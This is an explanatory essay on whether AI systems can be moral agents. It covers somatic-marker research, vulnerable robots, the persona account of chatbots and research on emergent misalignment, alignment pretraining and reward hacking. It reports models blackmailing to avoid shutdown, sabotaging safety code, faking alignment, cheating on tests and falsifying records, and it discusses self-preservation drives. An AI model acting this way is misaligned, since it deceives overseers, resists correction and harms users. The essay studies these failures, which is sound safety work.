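Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but language models don't need randomness, since developers can set a model to take the most probable word every time. How the model arrives at its probabilities matters more. Functionalists think a state is a belief or a commitment because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. On their view, describing a model as a calculator of word probabilities leaves open whether it has commitments, just as describing a brain as a mass of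 firing cells leaves open whether its owner means to keep a promise. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has sampled.

The July agent that promised to sacrifice its own task, and then stalled, is a good test case. A functionalist could describe this as a commitment followed by a temptation to break it. Keshet would say that the agent was repeating patterns from human writing and that the promise meant nothing to it. More behavioural evidence would not settle the disagreement, because Keshet holds that no similarity in behaviour shows that a system's states mean anything to it.

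Fenoglio thinks answerability is a standing that people give one another, so we can't find it by examining a machine by itself. Similarly, knowing a lot of law doesn't make someone a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing. If they could, it isn't obvious why they would have to restrict it to machines with bodies.

A body that can be harmed might still matter for holding a machine to account. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that the law only works on beings that respond to penalties. People respond partly because they can suffer. Prison is a punishment because our lives are short and we hate to spend them there. But Schmitz and Bryson add that institutions need the responsiveness itself, so penalties might deter an AI that reliably acted to avoid losing money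 or computing power. This would not satisfy Véliz, who thinks locking up a robot would be mere theatre because the robot doesn't value its freedom. She also worries that blaming machines would let their builders escape responsibility. That is a good reason to keep holding the builders responsible, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't share the blame.

### Patients who knew better

The best-known scientific evidence that feeling matters to conduct comes from people with brain damage. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of the front of his brain to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests and reasoned normally about the moral dilemmas researchers gave him. But he could not hold a job, went bankrupt in a business venture and got divorced twice. He could list sensible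 options for any problem and still not know which to choose. Damasio noticed that Elliot also seemed to feel very little.

Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"):

1. A choice turns out badly, and the body reacts, for instance with a racing heart or a sinking stomach.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and low in the brain, learns to connect that kind of choice with the reaction.
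3. When the person next considers a similar choice, the brain brings back the reaction, or simulates it without involving the rest of the body.
4. The feeling marks the option as bad before the person has finished thinking about it, which leaves fewer options to consider.

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa introduced a card game to test people like Elliot. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a fine, and nobody tells the player which decks are best.

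| Decks | Pay per card | Pay for ten cards | Fines in ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | Gain $250 |

A player who took only from A and B would use up the loan after 80 cards. Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept going back to A and B.

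In a later version, published in 1997, the researchers measured how much players sweated and periodically stopped the game to ask what they knew. The ten healthy players began to sweat when about to pick from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. The six patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly. This is close to what Véliz would expect of a being that knows what is right but is not moved by it, although the game tests looking after one's own money rather than concern for others.

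Steven Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999) then described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings. But they lied and stole without remorse, and punishment made little difference. They also failed the card game. Unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of young children. This suggests that people need these feelings to learn morality, but can rely on what they have learned if they lose the feelings later. The study covered only two people, but Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference in a larger group. Patients with early damage were more likely to approve of harming others for their own benefit.

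### What the card game leaves uncertain

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that healthy players had been choosing well without knowing why. They repeated the game and asked much more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and how much players expected to win from it. When players chose well, they nearly always knew enough to explain why, and many knew which decks were better before they acted on it. The earlier questions had been too vague to reveal this. So the sweating might have resulted from what players knew about the decks, and need not have guided their choices.

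This does not explain why some patients knew which decks were bad and still chose them. They may have found it hard to abandon an early favourite, since the first few cards make A and B look like the best decks. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage played as well as healthy people.

Researchers have also tested whether choosing well depends on signals from the body. N. T. North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) found that people with injuries high in the spinal cord, who receive far fewer such signals, performed normally on the Iowa gambling task. In 2004 Heather Heims and colleagues found the same in people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents most bodily reactions such as sweating or a racing heart. Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis can explain these results because it allows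 the brain to simulate a bodily reaction, but this explanation makes the body less important. If a simulation is enough once the brain has learned it, a machine might use one too, unless the simulation can be learned only from a real body.

As children, the two young adult patients could be hurt like anyone else, but this did not teach them to behave well. Whatever they lacked was in the brain, so a body that can be harmed, even with normal intelligence, is not enough to make a moral agent.

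The patients show that people depend on feeling to turn judgement into action, and possibly to learn morality at all. Their cases are much weaker evidence about machines, which might use something other than feeling. Elliot got stuck because none of his options stood out. A language model doesn't get stuck this way, because training has made some actions more likely than others. A critic can still object that the model doesn't care which action it takes, but Elliot's decisions went wrong for a different reason.

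### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers want to give machines feelings, or something that works like them. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots with soft, sensor-filled skins that could detect damage. Like animals, these robots would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio hope that things would then matter to the robot because they affected its survival, and suggest linking its feelings to those of others so that it would have a reason to treat them well. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) warn that an AI that can recognise suffering but does not share in it would resemble a sociopath. They too recommend making machines vulnerable.

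Tests of these ideas have mostly been small simulations. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven trained a network to recognise images, such as handwritten digits, and made those images able to help or disrupt the network's own ability to learn. It coped better than an ordinary network when the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This suggests that vulnerability can be useful, but the experiment did not involve morality.

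In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) studied something closer to morality, which is whether agents learn to help each other. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents that each had to regulate their own internal state. The agents learned to help when a partner's state affected their own, but not when they could only observe it.

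For example, suppose the ideal energy level is 10, and an agent's distress is the square of its distance from 10. The agent has 8 units of energy and its partner has 3.

| | Before | After the agent gives one unit | Change in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's distress | 2² = 4 | 3² = 9 | +5 |
| Partner's distress | 7² = 49 | 6² = 36 | −13 |
| Both together | 53 | 45 | −8 |

Giving leaves an agent worse off if it feels only its own distress, even when it can see that its partner is hungry, but better off if it feels its partner's distress as strongly as its own. So the agents helped because the researchers had rewarded them for reducing their partner's need as well as their own. A programmer could instead reward an agent directly for helping, without giving it any needs of its own. To show that vulnerability matters, researchers would have to find that vulnerable agents help in new situations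 where agents rewarded directly for helping do not.

Feeling distress at another's suffering does not always make people kind. Someone upset by the sight of a beggar can give money or cross the street to avoid him. A robot that acted only to end its own distress might likewise learn to turn its cameras away from a suffering person instead of helping.

Making a machine vulnerable could also make it dangerous, because it might resist being switched off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, since it could not achieve the goal once it was off. A machine that wants to survive only to fetch the coffee loses that reason once it has brought the coffee, but one that values its own survival would always have a reason to protect itself. Designers could make a robot mind damage without minding shutdown, as people mind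 injury but not sleep. That would be safer, but it would weaken Man and Damasio's proposal, which relies on the robot's existence being at stake.

If the proposal succeeded completely, the robot would also be able to suffer, so it would be a moral patient. To make a tool behave better, its makers would have created a being that can be wronged. Semler's unfeeling agent might avoid this problem, though Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it.

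### What human bodies need

Machines may have to consider human bodies whether or not they have their own. Alignment researchers usually try to infer people's values from their statements and choices. But our bodies regulate blood sugar, fight cancers and sustain pregnancies, mostly without our knowledge. These processes have goals in the modest sense that a thermostat does, and those goals can conflict with what a person says. A girl with anorexia may insist that she doesn't want to eat even when her heart is close to failing. A robot judo partner that took "don't hold back" literally could break someone's arm. So an AI that attended only to people's statements could seriously harm them.

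This is a good reason to teach AI systems a lot of physiology, but it does not show that a body's goals have authority of their own. The anorexic girl's heart matters because she will probably be glad later to be alive, and most doctors respect a dying patient's refusal of further treatment even if the patient's body is still fighting the disease. An AI also does not need a body to know physiology, just as a male obstetrician can look after a pregnancy without having had one.

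### Good advice and good conduct

Language models already make good moral judgments by some measures. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) used dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated the advice of OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

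Such ratings show how good the advice seems to readers, who may be partly judging its tone. Raters also see one answer at a time, which can hide inconsistencies. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared answers to the same dilemma in different wordings. Most models they tested leaned towards "no", so a model could advise against an action and then, when the researchers reversed the question, advise against refraining from it. People did not show this bias. A model whose advice changes with the wording is responding partly to something other than moral reasons. The researchers traced the problem to the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to correct it without giving the model a body.

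Even perfect advice would not show that a model acts well. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not clearly less likely than those other professors to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. They had bodies, feelings and expert judgement, and still did not reliably do what they thought was right.

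Language models can show a similar gap. The agent that refused to join the July attack probably ran on the same model as most of those that took part. If so, the model could make the judgement, but only some of its instances acted on it. To find out whether a model acts on the moral reasons it can state, researchers have to watch how it behaves when acting well would stop it from completing its task. Consistently good behaviour would be evidence of sensitivity to reasons and of control, but it would not show whether the model felt anything, because a moral zombie would behave just as well.

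## What does an AI learn about conduct from human writing?

Neither the agent that refused to join the July attack nor the agents that took part had ever been burgled or hurt. Both kinds of conduct must draw on what the model learned in training, and it was trained mostly on text.

To predict text well, a model has to keep track of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. An Anthropic model that had only been pretrained continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, a model needs information about what each of them wants, what Linda doesn't know, and how someone might betray a friend without openly refusing to help.

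A model can learn how betrayal works from what people say about it, much as blind people learn about colour. Novels, court reports and advice columns describe who wronged whom, what excuse the wrongdoer gave and whether anyone accepted it. But pretraining doesn't favour good conduct, because a model has to predict both sermons and swindlers' letters.

### From many characters to one

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain how a chatbot gets its character in roughly four steps:

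1. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate a great many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AIs from films.
2. Developers present a user's request as part of a dialogue with an assistant, and the model predicts what the assistant would write next.
3. In post-training, developers make some of the assistant's answers more likely. Each answer is also evidence about what sort of character would give it, so training changes the assistant's apparent personality as well as its answers.
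4. When a new request arrives, the model predicts what a character with that personality would do.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version of the third step, in which training works like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose developers train a model on answers that add a security hole to a program without telling the user. The model might start with three hypotheses about who would write such answers. The numbers in this example are made up.

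| Character | Probability at the start | Chance of writing such an answer | Probability after one example | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 90% | 1% | 36% | 2% |
| Careless | 8% | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| Malicious | 2% | 40% | 32% | 78% |

Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the chance that the character would give such an answer, divided by the sum of these products for all three characters. After two examples, the model would assign most of the probability to the malicious character, and it would predict that such a character behaves badly in other ways too. If the user had asked for an insecure program, all three characters would have written one, so the probabilities would stay at 90%, 8% and 2%.

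Real training is probably more complicated than this. Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat beyond the evidence, partly because post-training creates a few internal features that were not there before. The result also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. For example, if careless programmers left such holes as often as malicious ones, the model would end up 80% confident that the assistant was careless. It is therefore easier to explain a surprising result this way afterwards than to predict one.

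### Evidence for the persona account

Some of the evidence comes from odd claims chatbots make about themselves. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised to deliver a customer's goods in person and claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. Nobody had a reason to train models to make these claims, but they make sense if the model based its assistant partly on people, who have clothes and laptops. A disembodied system can therefore play a character who has a body.

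Training can also change a character in ways that developers did not demonstrate. Researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Others trained a model on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had shown it no German answers.

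Researchers have also found a direction inside models that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding features left over from pretraining than new ones, which would make their account look stronger than it is.

They are also unsure whether the assistant's character explains everything a chatbot does. They describe several other possibilities, including a "shoggoth", which is AI researchers' nickname for an alien mind behind a friendly mask and comes from a monster in horror fiction.

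| View | Where goals come from | Would knowing the assistant's character be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the model simulates neutrally | Yes |
| Router | The characters and a simple mechanism that switches between them | No, because the switching can serve a goal that no character has |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who is playing the assistant | Only if the actor never lets its own aims affect the part |
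| Story | The plot, which may call for a helpful assistant to turn bad | No |
| Shoggoth | The model itself, whose goals may be alien | No |

Post-training may give a model preferences that affect what it writes even when it isn't writing as the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between asking for a probability puzzle and asking for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was not writing as the assistant. It made the coin land on the puzzle 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The assistant's preferences may have carried over to other characters, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

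Marks and colleagues think the persona account could become less accurate if developers train models for work unlike anything in human writing, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. A robot's motor commands might be a similar case, since novels describe kind people but don't record the joint angles of their arms.

### How bad conduct spreads

The security-hole example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with hidden security flaws. The model then gave bad answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes asserting that AIs should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of these bad answers at about 20%, up from 0% before the training. Emergent misalignment is this spread of bad conduct from narrow training to unrelated behaviour.

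Betley and colleagues also trained a model on almost the same programs but presented them as material for a security course. The wider bad behaviour largely disappeared, so it depended on the apparent reason for writing the flawed code, not just on the code itself.

Emergent misalignment can also arise in ordinary training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work in which Anthropic researchers found it under realistic conditions. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chats but not when it carried out tasks. The problem went away when the researchers used documents to break the model's association between cheating for reward and being bad.

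Several recent experiments support the persona explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal states that exists before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training all use. The researchers changed these directions in different ways:

- Removing them from the internal states throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%.
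- Adding them to a model with no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.
- Removing them only from the updates to the model's weights made almost no difference.

The last result counts against the idea that bad conduct spreads merely because training on one task disturbs performance on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before the bad training could predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This also suggests that fine-tuning draws on something the model learned earlier.

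*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises this explanation for relying on complicated and subjective manipulations of internal states. It instead examines whether the model already represents the bad examples and the wider misconduct similarly before fine-tuning, in which case the spread might not be surprising. Both explanations could be right, since the model might represent them similarly because the same sort of character would write them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads, which are small components that move information between words, were in the same places in every misaligned model tested, though heads in the same place can do different jobs in different models.

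The percentages are less reliable than they look. Researchers usually ask another language model to score each answer, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate changes substantially with a different judge or cut-off. The usual measure also doesn't separate bad intentions from a general loss of ability. Both problems make it risky to compare rates across papers, but they don't easily explain why the same flawed programs did much less harm when they came with an innocent reason.

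If the persona explanation is right, models have learned from text that different kinds of wrongdoing go together. This is useful moral knowledge, but it may be exaggerated. In stories, a character who cheats at cards is often cruel as well, but many real people cut corners at work and are kind to their neighbours. A model that has learned about villains mainly from fiction might generalise too readily from one fault to a thoroughly bad character.

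### Changing what models read about AI

The training text also contains characters who are AIs, and many of them are murderous. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the idea that a model trained on such stories learns to expect AIs to behave badly and then behaves that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by another 50 billion of higher-quality text, but the four read different things about AI:

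- The unfiltered model read whatever the text happened to contain about AI.
- The filtered model read almost nothing about AI, because the researchers removed documents with terms such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI". This took out about 9% of the web text.
- The third model read the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AIs behaving badly, which made up about 1% of its training.
- The fourth read the same amount about AIs behaving well.

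The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents described AIs in those situations. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbooks, and the researchers made no artificial documents for them.

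The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad option. The two right-hand columns show the results after identical post-training, with an instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before | Articles, after | Textbooks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
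| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They also worked on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But the textbook questions were quite similar to the others, because the same AI wrote both sets in the same format about the same kinds of danger.

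The benefit of filtering is less certain. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, which would pull its score towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore come from this bias rather than from what the models had read about AI.

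Training on bad examples made the model slightly worse on the article questions before post-training, but after post-training it chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered model, 21% of the time against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may learn what to avoid more easily if it already represents bad behaviour clearly. The improvement appeared only when the bad examples were spread throughout training. When the researchers added them near the end, models chose the bad option on 67% to 74% of the article questions before post-training and on 42% to 43% afterwards. Good examples also worked well when added near the end, so developers can use them without restarting training.

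Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, but it helped far less than the documents about specific dangers. Much of a story is scenery and plot, which may teach a small model little about whether an AI should deceive its developers.

Training on text about good AIs also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport, all four became broadly misaligned. One of the models trained on the extra good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

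The models in this experiment were far smaller than leading ones, and Tice and colleagues trained only one for each main condition. They skipped the long reinforcement learning that companies now use. The test was also multiple choice, and a model that picks the honest option there might still lie to finish a task.

### Larger models and real tasks

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes how OpenAI repeated part of the experiment with three versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, programming and other questions, but without safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

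On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the version trained on good documents and the version trained on bad ones did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The version trained on good documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not clearly differ.

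These results suggest that a model learns something narrower than good character from the documents. Good and bad documents led to equal scores, which suggests that reading about dangerous AI may help simply by introducing the subject.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter under which work is shared fairly, with no mention of cost. They then showed it 8,192 assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

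The researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this training. Its answers in conversation still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

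Those 164 examples made up only 2% of the total, but they were the only ones that showed which motive should win, because the other 98% fitted both. A person might also conclude from 164 such decisions that the charter was just for show. Even so, developers of large models can't easily check every example for this kind of conflict. Most of the results come from one simple invented world and a single training run per condition, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

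In tests from 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional situations to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic blamed this mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

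According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training Claude on situations very like those in a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve behaviour on a separate test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour even in situations unlike those in the texts. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and the best results came from also teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better.

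Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a consistent result in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They had two models read different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. An example rarely shows the reason for an action, but reading can supply one. Anthropic's stories may have worked better than *Huckleberry Finn* because Claude is a much more capable model, or because the stories were closer to the character the company wanted. No published experiment separates these explanations.

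### What reading leaves out

Human writing contains norms, the reasons people give for them, and many examples of people keeping or breaking them. A model can learn all of this without a body. But the people who wrote it had bodies, and their writing is full of concerns that come from being mortal. A character modelled on them may fear being switched off, even if its developers could restart it in a minute. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to write about AIs with traits that are rare in human stories, such as being comfortable with shutdown or with having no lasting memory.

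Text also describes the consequences of people's actions, but a model that learns from it doesn't face them. A child who lies has to face her friends the next morning. A model can read about a liar whose friends stop believing him, but in pretraining its own mistakes lead only to small adjustments to its weights. Post-training adds some consequences, but often these are only a rater's opinion of an answer. For example, a model that recommends the wrong dose for a sick child may get a low rating from someone who never meets the child.

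## What changes when an AI learns from its own experience?

Developers could instead reward the model according to whether the child recovers. It would then learn from the results of its advice, and no rater would have to guess. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that future AI systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They think AI systems have nearly used up the human writing that could still improve them.

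### Learning from consequences

An imitator improves by becoming more like its examples, so it has trouble surpassing them. A system that learns from consequences doesn't have this limit. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more, using software to check each one.

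They want agents to learn like this outside mathematics too. Such agents would differ from a typical chatbot in four ways:

- They would learn continuously for months or years, and could accept a loss now for a gain later. A chatbot carries little over from one conversation to the next.
- They would act on the world directly, for example by running code, pointing a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory.
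- Their rewards would come from measured outcomes. Someone who eats a cake can report whether it tasted good, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict it.
- They could reason in ways that do not resemble human thought.

None of this requires the agent to have its own body. A program can get physical experience by temporarily controlling a laboratory's robot arm, or non-physical experience by trading online or running code.

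Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation preserves mistakes. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world. This argument is less convincing for moral mistakes, because no experiment can show whether slavery is wrong. Many people who turned against slavery did learn from experience, including the testimony of slaves, but they also had to care about what they heard.

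Both men have since started companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. It was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

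### An assistant that wants you to sleep well

Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who asks an assistant to improve her fitness. The assistant's reward could depend on her heart rate, how long she sleeps and how many steps she takes. A neural network would set how much each measurement counts, and her feedback would adjust that network, so a few comments from her could guide a great deal of learning. If the assistant started to do something she disliked, she would complain and the reward would change. Silver and Sutton think people could correct many badly chosen rewards this way before those rewards did much damage, though they accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

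Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but points out that the assistant could earn more reward by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, drugging the user to make her sleep, or forcing her to exercise. If her feedback affects the reward, the assistant could also gain by manipulating that feedback. Byrnes thinks every combination of measurements can go wrong like this, so choosing between them cleverly doesn't help.

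A made-up example shows what feedback can and can't fix. Suppose the assistant gets one point for each hour of the user's recorded sleep, and one point for every 5 beats per minute her recorded resting heart rate is below 70. She also rates the assistant from 0 to 10, and its reward is the sum of the points and the rating. This formula is much simpler than Silver and Sutton's adjustable network.

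| What the assistant does | Recorded sleep | Recorded heart rate | Points from the tracker | User's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 hours | 70 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Suggests evening walks and an earlier bedtime | 7 hours | 65 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Talks her into sedatives and a drug that slows the heart | 8 hours | 55 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Falsifies the tracker's records | 8 hours | 50 | 12 | 9 | 21 |

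On the tracker's points alone, the drugs score 11 and good advice scores 8. Including her rating puts good advice ahead, because the drugs make her feel terrible. This is the sort of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind. But falsifying the records scores highest of all, because she is delighted with her apparent progress. She may eventually notice that she is as tired as ever. If her rating then dropped to 1, falsification would score only 13, and good advice would again come out ahead.

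Byrnes expects such corrections to keep working for a while. Developers already train an agent, see what it does wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He thinks this will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and work around it. A capable assistant might falsify the records only slightly, so that nobody would check them. Rewarding it for a single night's sleep would give it less reason to scheme over long periods, but would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

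The table shows which action would earn the most, but a trained agent may not look for that action. Agents judge plans by what they have learned to value, which can differ from the reward. Byrnes gives the example that many people avoid addictive drugs because their brains would find them so rewarding. Similarly, an assistant that had earned its rewards through honest advice might come to value good advice. Byrnes thinks such differences are unlikely to cancel out the flaws in the reward, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect that they would. Byrnes is nearly certain that the result would be a callous AI, but his argument doesn't justify that much confidence, because the result depends on what training would produce. Still, it is up to the people who want to build such agents to show that the agents would be safe.

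In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that programmers have to write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. A developer could instead have a language model judge whether the user is healthier, but then the reward would depend on human writing again, and the assistant might learn to fool the judge.

### When cheating pays

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted, as in the last row of the table. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several related terms, including "specification gaming". In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

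In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) measured what else changes when a language model learns to cheat. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. For example, the model could write a program that stopped before the tests ran, or one that recognised the test questions and printed the expected answers. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating nearly 100% of the time by the end.

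The researchers then put the trained models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model was an assistant at a trading firm and could gain a bigger role by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor the model's internal states. They combined the results with those of an automated audit into a misconduct score. The score rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

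In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's production training also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later saw some of the same spread from cheating to other misbehavior in other models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that many such experiments have an important weakness because researchers plant the cheating through hints or examples. These experiments show what can follow from cheating, but not how often cheating would arise by itself.

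Giving the model an innocent reason to cheat seems to limit how far the bad behavior spreads, as with Betley's flawed programs. Both MacDiarmid's team and Jose and Stastny told their models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but they otherwise behaved much more like models that had never learned to cheat. The institute's researchers found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, so this may not always work.

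Jose and Stastny also tested whether reading documents beforehand could give the model the same protection. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then defended this view even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents.

| Training before the model learned to cheat | Runs | Misconduct score after it learned |
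|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents that approve of reward hacking | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the real division gave the biggest difference between the groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This result makes it doubtful that documents alone can break the link between cheating and being bad. *Alignment midtraining for animals* described Anthropic's solution as breaking that link with documents, but Jose and Stastny describe it as an instruction in the prompt.

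Reading did create a new link. When Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, and then taught it to cheat, its moral reasoning appealed to consequences more often. They suspect that the old link was harder to change because it had appeared so often in the pretraining text. They tested only one model on one set of problems, and their documents contained a tiny amount of text compared with its pretraining data.

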